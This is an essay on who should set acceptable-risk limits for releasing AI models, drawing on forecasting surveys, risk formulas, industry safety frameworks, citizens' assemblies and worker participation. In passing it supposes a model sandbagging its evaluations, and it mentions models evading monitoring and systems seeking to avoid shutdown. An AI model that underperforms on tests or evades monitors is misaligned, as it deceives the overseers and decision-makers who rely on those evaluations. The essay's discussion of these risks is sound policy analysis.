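A survey on biological weapons shows that specialists can be far off in predicting AI progress. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests indicated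 that a model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' estimate of a fivefold increase in risk may be about right, but it rests on assumptions about who would use such help and how, which no experiment has tested.

The obvious reply to Friedman is that an imperfect expert may still do better than a layperson. A police officer who has investigated ransomware gangs (criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand payment) will sometimes mispredict the gangs' next move, but probably less often than a randomly chosen citizen. Friedman cannot defend the citizen's judgement in reply because, as Moore points out, he thinks ordinary people who form opinions about policy are just as radically ignorant. His argument therefore counts against the claim that experts meet a minimum standard, but much less against the claim that they do better than laypeople.

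However, an overconfident expert can make a worse decision than a layperson who knows less. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a serious attack in the first year at one in a thousand and recommends a general release, when the true figure is one in twenty. A layperson who has no idea of the figure, and therefore proposes starting with a few vetted customers, would make the better decision. Keeping records of experts' past predictions would help, because they can reveal overconfidence that isn't apparent from an expert's job title.

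Friedman proposes making it easier for people to leave arrangements that harm them, so that less depends on anyone's predictions. Moore objects that experts would still have to design such a system. The system would also do little for the hospital's patients, because they cannot opt out of the risk that a stranger will misuse the model.

The people who know most about misuse may not be AI researchers. Police officers know about criminals, and a hospital's head of security knows which of its systems are out of date. But there is little evidence that either can predict the overall amount of misuse, and being able to build a powerful model doesn't make someone especially qualified to predict it.

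### How likely a rare disaster is

Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody can learn to forecast AI catastrophes this way, because none has happened. The best substitutes are structured forecasts and surveys, which show what informed people believe and how much they disagree.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The other 89 were "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

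The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2 percent and 0.38 percent, and the gap between the two groups barely narrowed after months of argument.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the AI-related experts an 8.6 percent chance. The experts came closer, which is some reason to take their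 greater worry seriously. But predicting that a model will solve hard mathematics problems is very different from predicting that it will kill people, and even the experts had thought the mathematics result unlikely.

Asking more researchers does not remove the difficulty. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median estimate was 5 percent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap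 that size suggests that the wording shaped many of the answers.

Many people who build AI have also not studied the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Researchers may have good reasons to reject that idea, but those who have never heard of it cannot have assessed it. A senior job in machine learning is evidence of reputation and of skill in a neighbouring field, but only weak evidence of expertise, in Goldman's sense, on catastrophic risk.

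Specialists treat the methods for assessing these risks as unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists predicting AI's effects on society and assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research. Better forecasters may help, and some of them may be AI systems. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) analyses a contest in which the best AI systems and professional forecasters finished in a statistical tie. But such contests can only score questions that resolve soon, and success on those may not carry over to predicting a disaster that has never occurred.

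Some of these forecasters may well be right about the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can yet tell which ones, so no group has shown that it meets Goldman's minimum on this question. Most of the superforecasters had no special training in AI, yet their overall record on the short-term questions was about as good as the experts'. They are far better at forecasting than most people, so a typical lay representative might not do as well. Still, their record shows that skill at weighing evidence can partly make up for a lack of technical training, and an executive or an engineer may have no more of that skill than a well-chosen outsider.

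## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Even if the forecasters' difficulties were resolved and everyone at the developer agreed that releasing the new model carried a 0.5 percent chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals, someone would still have to judge whether better software is worth that risk. Knowing how the model works is not enough to make that judgment. A safety-critical decision is therefore only partly technical. But the technical part is hard to separate from the rest, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute.

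### One estimate, two decisions

Let B be the benefit of releasing a model if the release succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and p the probability of failure. Withholding the model brings neither the benefit nor the loss. The expected value of releasing it is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L).

Two directors could agree on every fact, including the 0.5 percent risk, the good the model would do and the number of patients an attack would harm, and still disagree about whether to release it. The first thinks the loss would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, so that director would accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, and would release the model. The second thinks the loss would be 999 times as bad, so that director would accept a risk of only 0.1 percent and would not release it. Another month of testing would not settle the disagreement, because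 it is about how to weigh the loss against the benefit.

Selling only to vetted customers might be a compromise. If that brought 40 percent of the benefit and cut the chance of failure to 0.02 percent, both directors would prefer it to no release. The first would still rather release the model to everyone, because the expected value would be 0.5B, compared with 0.38B for the restricted release. The second would choose the restricted release, valuing it at 0.2B and a general release at minus 4B.

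Their values matter here only because the estimate lies between their limits. At 0.01 percent both would release the model to everyone rather than withhold it, and at 5 percent neither would. If every reasonable weighing of hospitals against software put the limit between 0.1 and 1 percent, testers who showed that the risk was far outside that range would in practice settle the decision. A defender of the expertise objection can fairly say that many cases are like this. But estimates for rare disasters are seldom good enough to settle a decision this way. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the chance of human extinction from AI. If estimates of the risk of a hospital attack differed as much, a director's limit could easily fall between them.

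### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up benefits and losses without asking who gets them. Suppose the developer would earn $1 billion from the release, and a successful attack would cost other people $99 billion. Weighing one against the other gives a limit of 1 percent. But if the company is worth only $20 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, and from their point of view the limit is 1/21, or nearly 5 percent. An executive who understood the risk perfectly and served the shareholders faithfully would accept far too much of it. (The error can go the other way, too. If most of the benefit goes to hospitals that repair their software, a company that counts only its own profit may be too cautious.)

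A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 percent risk of death has weighed that risk against the hope of a cure, but nobody asks the same patient to consent to the risk of releasing an AI system. Many people think imposing a risk on someone requires a much larger benefit than letting that person choose it.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Because releasing a model for download can't be undone, there is a reason to wait even when the expected value of release is positive. The developer may learn something during the delay and can still release the model later.

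People also differ in their attitude to risk. Someone who would go to greater lengths to avoid a one in a thousand chance of a thousand deaths than to avoid one certain death has not made an arithmetical mistake, even though the two are equally bad in expected value. Others go further and hold that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this view to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management.

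Finally, a risk limit could be set for each model, each company or each year, and no single developer is well placed to choose among these. A 0.5 percent risk may look tolerable for one release, but if developers make a hundred such releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 39 percent.

An economist could add a term to the formula for each of these considerations. But every new term needs a weight, and choosing the weight is another value judgement.

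### Values in the test results

So far the directors have treated the testers' 0.5 percent as a plain fact. According to an old argument in the philosophy of science, values affect such facts too. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly ask for more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

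Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extends the argument from a study's conclusion to earlier steps in the research. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The rats had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and some of the slides were borderline. Classifying those as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while classifying them as harmless makes it more likely that people will fall ill. Pathologists have to classify the slides somehow, and Douglas argues that it is right for them to consider the consequences of error when they do.

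Testers in the release case would also face borderline results. Sometimes the model, with its safeguards on, will give a hired attacker half of a working method and then refuse to continue. The testers can record that as a success or a failure for the safeguards, and the claim that the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten depends on many such judgments. Because these judgments partly reflect the testers' values, a board that receives only the final figure accepts some of those values without reviewing them.

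Richard Jeffrey gave the classic reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. Reporting probabilities is also practical, because one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, and no single standard of proof would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), answers that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a range instead of a single figure.

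Hedging would solve much of the problem. The testers could report that the safeguards stopped between 85 and 93 percent of attempts, depending on how one counts partial answers. But they could not hedge every small choice they made in designing and scoring the tests, and an honest range for the chance of a hospital attack might run from 0.01 to 5 percent, which would be too wide to help either director.

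But Jeffrey and Betz give the expertise objection little support, even if they are entirely right. They keep science free of value judgements by having scientists hand the decision to someone else. If testers should only report the risk, their expertise gives them no claim to decide how much of it patients should bear. Douglas's view supports the objection better, since it leaves experts with value judgements that outsiders would find hard to take over. If Douglas is right, it also matters who employs the experts and what they stand to gain.

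### Who has set the limits

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that failures that would prevent a US commercial aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, chose that standard. Britain's nuclear regulator likewise treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

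Governments have left more of the choice to AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks they would consider intolerable. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a developer may not train a system further or release it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies have mostly published capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a system can do, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. They provide little information about how many people would try to misuse those abilities or how well the targets could defend themselves.

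Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from older dangerous industries. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. No company set a firm numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. The developer in the release case could use a policy like these to look up which capabilities would cause concern, but not whether stopping nine attacks in ten is good enough. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so some may have consulted outsiders without recording it.

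Legislators have begun to choose some of the numbers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The table compares these laws with two company policies and the older industries.

| Who chose the limit | Harm | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
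| UK nuclear regulator | Death | One in 10,000 per plant per year |
| California and New York legislatures | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None stated |

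OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than the one the two legislatures chose, and nothing in computer science explains the difference. The laws also let the companies decide what goes in the last column. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company must therefore keep to its own limit, but it largely decides what that limit is.

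Companies have a fair excuse for leaving the last column blank. Engineers can use long experience to estimate how often an aircraft part fails, but nobody has comparable records for AI. Anterola and colleagues tried to work out common thresholds from expected harm, which they calculated by multiplying the yearly number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. They subtracted the harm that attackers would do without AI and adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons but produced figures for cyberattacks, though they offered their inputs only as illustrations.

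Their calculation also shows how the choice of baseline can change the result. One estimate puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that added $10 billion in damage would raise the first figure by 2 percent and the second by 60 percent. Anterola and colleagues prefer the worldwide estimate because most victims' losses are never reported to the FBI, which is a good technical reason. But whether a 2 percent rise is acceptable is not a technical question, and they say that their method does not determine release decisions.

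Some developers judge a new model's risk by comparing it with what rivals already sell. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise gradually while each release looks harmless. Whether to accept "others would do it anyway" as an excuse is a moral choice, and a company that builds the comparison into its policy has made that choice for everyone else.

In aviation, an industry that has managed deadly risks for decades, the firm that profits from a risk does not decide how much of it the public must accept. This does not prove that lay people should set the limits, because the aviation regulator employs many specialists and its standard did not come from a vote.

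### A limit and a way to measure it

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed how to limit AI's abilities. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers track their progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On the scale reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to promise not to pass a common limit, which he did not specify, until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

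Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They also did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did write that society must decide how far such systems should exceed human intelligence.

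Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own scores, but finds perplexity an inadequate basis for a limit. It captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks for rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that companies could make their scores look worse without weakening their models. He also argues that a limit on the first stage would push companies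 towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Others found further problems. Models read and predict text in small pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so a simple comparison of scores per token would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that models anyone can download still improved at a given perplexity, about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

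Nearly all of this argument is about the measure, and that part requires expertise. A citizen could not have told from first principles that perplexity would rank GPT-4.5 above o3. But no measurement can settle whether AI should become much more capable than people, or how soon. Altman and Brockman themselves leave that question to society, yet they ask the developers to agree on the limits and describe no way for society to take part.

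The exchange also supports one reply on behalf of experts, that people often need technical knowledge even to pose a question about values. Lay representatives who wanted to hold back the most capable models and voted for a strict limit on perplexity would not have achieved what they wanted. Similarly, directors who did not know that a developer can restrict a model to vetted customers would think they had to choose between the hospitals' safety and the hospitals' software. This is a strong argument against having lay people set a limit without expert help, but a weaker one for letting experts set it, because Kaplan explained what was wrong with the measure in a short article, and a representative who had read it could have asked for a better measure.

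The choice of a measure also depends on values. Kaplan's main concern is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, so he would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how well models evade monitoring. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants at least as much attention paid to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether monitoring is getting better, as to the usual scores. A hospital director might care more about a model's ability to break into old software. Experts can say which measure best tracks a given danger, but somebody must first decide which danger to worry about. Robert Dahl similarly thought that the crucial judgements in nuclear weapons policy were moral. Some philosophers believe that people can be experts in ethics too, but even they have no particular reason to expect that expertise from people who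 test software.

### Public fear

A more worrying possibility is that the public would bring bad judgements about risk rather than good values. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that when different groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each activity. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked. But when they judged "risk", they also considered whether a danger was unfamiliar, whether people exposed themselves to it voluntarily, whether it could kill many at once, and how much they dreaded it. Slovic concluded that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts, and that it deserves respect.

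The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disputed this in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work. He argued that much of what looks like a richer idea of risk is error. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and when a bad outcome is vivid they almost stop caring how likely it is. In one experiment Sunstein discusses elsewhere, people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only about $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. He wants governments to rely more on specialists and cost-benefit analysis, though he accepts that they should respond to values people still hold after reflection. Slovic, Dan Kahan and others replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears often express their views about how society should be organised, and that Sunstein's approach treats those views as mistakes.

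Advanced AI has most of the features on Slovic's list. It is new, few people chose to be exposed to it, and it might cause a disaster. Public estimates of the danger can be very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose typical member put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power from AI at around 50 percent. That is ten times the median for a similar question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. But people who go to an event about AI risk don't represent the public, and AI advanced a great deal between the survey and the event. It is not obvious which group is closer to the truth.

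Both sides are partly right about the release case, and the earlier formula helps show where. Suppose a representative shares the first director's limit of 1 percent but believes, after a frightening news story, that the chance of an attack is 5 percent when the evidence supports 0.5 percent. This person will vote against a release that their own values favour. That is the kind of error Sunstein describes, and better information would correct it. Another representative accepts the 0.5 percent figure but votes against the release because the patients never agreed to the risk. This representative has made no error to correct, so an expert who overruled the vote would be replacing one set of values with another.

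In practice, it is hard to tell people's estimates of a risk from the limits they would accept, because they seldom report the two separately. A board could ask its members to report both before they vote. It should ask the experts as well, because outside influences affect their judgements of risk too. Slovic and his colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals were less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did.

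## How well citizens and workers judge technical questions

The expertise objection assumes that lay and worker representatives cannot judge the technical questions in a safety-critical decision, such as whether the safeguards work and how far to trust the tests. There are three main reasons to doubt this. A large group may be right more often than its individual members. Ordinary people may learn enough to judge these questions after hearing the evidence. Workers may know things from doing the job that their managers do not.

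### Many votes and one right answer

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority is when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake is no clue to anyone else's. His jury theorem states that, under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

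Let n be the number of voters, which is odd to avoid ties, and p the chance that each is right. The majority's chance of being right is then the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The result depends heavily on p:

| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 60% | about 98% |
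| 5 | 80% | about 94% |
| 101 | 45% | about 16% |

By majority vote, 101 people who are each only a little better than a coin toss can judge a question more accurately than five experts. But if each person is a little worse than a coin toss, the majority is usually wrong, and a bigger group would be wrong even more often.

The theorem does not guarantee that voters are more likely than not to be right, and the intuitive answer to a technical question is sometimes wrong. In the release case, if safeguards stop nine attempts in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. Stopping nine in ten sounds reassuring, so a hundred people who had never thought about repeated attempts could easily agree on the wrong answer.

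Independence is an even bigger problem. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never speak can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Everyone who votes on the release will have read the testers' report, so if the model was sandbagging, the report will mislead all of them.

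When voters all rely on the same report, it can mislead them together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the report is sound for four releases in five, and each voter then has a two-thirds chance of being right. For the fifth release the report is misleading, and each voter's chance falls to one third. On average, each voter is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 voters would be right about 98 percent of the time. But because they share a report, the majority is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when the report is misleading, so it is right only about 80 percent of the time. Adding a million voters who read the same report would not help.

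Theorists have tried to preserve the assumption that voters err independently by considering only cases with the same evidence, since any remaining errors may be unrelated. But when that evidence is misleading, voters are wrong more often than right, so the assumption that they are competent fails. *Jury Theorems* calls this a "fundamental tension". It rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable, provided that voters' competence is high more often than it is low.

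Experts can share errors too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. If five advisers all rely on one set of tests, their agreement is much less reliable than the 94 percent in the table. A board worried about this would gain more from having a different team run a second set of tests than from adding lay or expert members.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It might apply to whether the safeguards would hold, but not to how much danger to hospitals is acceptable in return for better software, unless that question has a correct answer too.

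### The dispute over diversity

In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a different argument for mixed groups. Their theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", states conditions under which a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones. Hélène Landemore made the theorem a central part of her case for democracy.

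*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which two different solvers do better together than a team of copies of the best solver. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The first solver can improve a to b and c to d, the second can only improve b to c, and the third can only improve a to b. The first solver does best on average, but a team of its copies starting from a will stop at b. The first two solvers working together will go from a to b, then to c, then to d.

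Romaniega objects that the theorem's assumptions nearly guarantee this result. The theorem assumes that every solver ranks the solutions the same way, that nobody ever makes a solution worse, and that somebody can always improve on any solution except the best. The supposed team of experts consists of copies of a single person. In Romaniega's view, the mixed team wins because its second member has an ability that the first lacks, so the theorem does not show that diversity matters more than ability. He removes the copies, uses assumptions he considers more realistic, and proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

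The dispute continues. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already attacked Hong and Page's theorem in 2014. Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer replied to her, but Romaniega says their replies concentrate on Hong and Page's computer simulations. Landemore kept using the theorem after Thompson's attack. Romaniega does accept that diversity can help a group make decisions.

Whoever is right about the mathematics, the assumptions fit the release case badly. Two directors who weigh hospitals and software differently will not rank the options in the same way, and a director who misunderstands the safeguards can make a good plan worse. Still, a team of excellent AI engineers could get stuck on a problem that a hospital technician would solve at once, perhaps because the technician knows which scanners stop working after a software update. This is a reason to seek out such technicians, but drawing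 names at random is a poor way to find them.

### Citizens who hear the evidence

A few minutes of explanation would correct the mistake about repeated attacks. Citizens' assemblies rely on people's ability to learn in this way. The organisers invite a random sample of the population and draw lots among those who accept, so the members roughly mirror the public. The members then hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that such groups typically reach a high level of agreement, and mentions Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, a French one on climate change and a 2024 German one on disinformation.

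Nuclear power is a good test of the method because it came first in the lay rankings of risk that Slovic reported. In 2017 the South Korean government suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a group of citizens whether to finish them. According to the official committee that ran the process, 471 people studied the arguments for about a month and spent three days questioning experts from both sides. At the start, 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to abandon them and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent voted to finish them. President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned on cancelling the reactors, accepted the result.

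In 2016, about 350 South Australians spent six days examining a plan for their state to store other countries' nuclear waste for a fee, which a royal commission had recommended pursuing. Two-thirds of them concluded that the state should not go ahead under any circumstances. In their November report, they cited the lack of consent from Aboriginal people, distrust of the government and doubts about the promised profits. The state's premier dropped the plan in 2017.

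The Korean vote is evidence against the fear that lay people will always vote out of dread, and the South Australians scrutinised an economic forecast that a government might have preferred them to accept. But neither case shows that the citizens judged the risks correctly. The Koreans moved towards the view that most nuclear engineers would have favoured, perhaps because they learned something or perhaps only because the engineers were persuasive.

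*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries about AI in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. After hearing from experts, the jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that explained their decisions better. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on the results in its guidance to organisations that use AI.

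The jurors drew a sensible distinction within a week, but the organisers had told them how accurate each system was. In the release case, much of the dispute is about whether to believe the figures. The juries are therefore better evidence that lay people can weigh known risks than that they can tell whether someone has measured a risk properly.

A panel of 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, met over three weekends in early 2024 to advise on European AI policy while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council. The panel's recommendations were not binding, and they came too late to have much effect on the EU's AI Act, since negotiators had agreed on its main terms in December 2023.

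Organisers at vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, gathered opinions about AI online and picked the five most divisive statements for participants in a workshop to discuss. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares the participants' opinions before and after the discussion, and reports that deliberation shifted opinions and reduced polarisation, though by different amounts for different statements. Only 30 percent of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. That question is partly about values, so the rest may have had good reason not to change theirs. Less disagreement doesn't prove better judgement, because a group can come to agree on a wrong answer.

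Deliberation may even make shared errors more likely. People who hear the same witnesses and talk to each other for three days will know more, but their judgments will be less independent than those of strangers who vote by post. Whoever chooses the witnesses also has a lot of influence over the result. In the release case, an assembly that heard only from the developer's own testers might be well informed but still not learn about problems those testers had missed.

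The Korean citizens took about a month, and a delay that long is expensive in the release case. An assembly could more easily set a general standard in advance, such as how well safeguards must perform before a company may sell a model with dangerous abilities. Nobody would then have to convene a new assembly for every release.

### What workers learn on the job

*Employee voice* (Kenworthy, 2023) explains that Dutch works councils already have joint decision rights over health and safety at work. It adds that the law requires a council in every establishment with 50 or more employees, although a quarter of those establishments have none. Council members need no engineering degree, but they know which machine jams and which guard people remove to save time.

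Gerlsbeck and Herzog (2020), in *The epistemic potentials of workplace democracy*, make a general argument for using what workers know. They argue that companies operate in uncertain and changing conditions, and that democratic organisations are good at examining their own decisions and adapting. They reject the objection that companies already learn all they need from the market, and call for experiments with democratic practices at work. *Five Epistemic Arguments for Workplace Democracy Over Workplace Republicanism*, an article in the Journal of Social Philosophy, adds that democratic workplaces provide regular opportunities for dissent and help correct managers' bad habits of thought. The article compares democratic workplaces with ones that protect employees against arbitrary treatment without giving them control.

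The argument about dissent applies well to AI companies. A tester who doubts the safeguards may keep quiet if the head of product controls promotions, and a board with worker directors would give that tester someone else to tell. The argument about adapting is less convincing here, because an organisation can adapt only if it discovers its mistakes and survives them. Even then, a developer that learns from a wave of attacks on hospitals does so too late to protect the patients harmed in them.

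Ferreras calls AI workers the real experts. Because developers keep revising both their goals and their methods, she wants workers' "critical intuitions" to count every time a company makes a decision. She also quotes an open letter in which current and former AI workers wrote that they were among the few people able to hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them silent. She thinks whistleblower protection is not enough, partly because companies can offer departing staff generous payments tied to non-disclosure agreements.

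Employees plausibly notice problems first, but someone who has seen a model behave strangely does not necessarily know how likely it is to cause a disaster. Ferreras's claim is strongest as a reason to make sure that what employees have seen reaches the people who decide.

The American health care company Kaiser Permanente has agreed to use this sort of knowledge. In 2025 it negotiated a deal on AI with an alliance of unions representing 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, it was the first comprehensive agreement by a major US health care employer to include workers at every stage of AI decisions, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. A small group of senior people sets overall strategy, while thousands of front-line teams look for problems AI could solve.

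A nurse at such a company may well know better than a programmer which alarms everyone ignores. But the agreement covers AI in the company's own hospitals, where staff can see a tool fail and report it the same day. They could not directly observe how criminals on another continent would use a model that writes cyberattacks.

### Evidence from mines and German boards

The best evidence that organised workers can make dangerous work safer comes from coal mining. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared unionised and non-unionised underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Unionised mines had roughly 15 to 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries and, by her estimates, about 30 to 80 percent fewer deaths. They also reported more injuries in total. Morantz suspects that this reflects differences in reporting, so she relies on serious injuries and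 deaths, which are harder to hide.

The comparison does not prove that the unions caused the difference, and studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit. But the miners' union has safety committees at its mines, and they are a plausible explanation. The committees know the mine, and under the union's main contract they can pull miners out of an area they consider immediately dangerous.

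Miners have two advantages over AI workers in judging safety. They see small rock falls and faulty equipment often enough to learn which signs matter. They also risk their own lives if they judge wrongly, whereas a mistaken decision to release an AI system may harm patients outside the company.

The strongest study of workers on company boards is *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. Germany used to require certain companies to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers. In August 1994 it abolished the requirement for newly founded stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. The economists could therefore compare companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change, which were otherwise likely to be similar.

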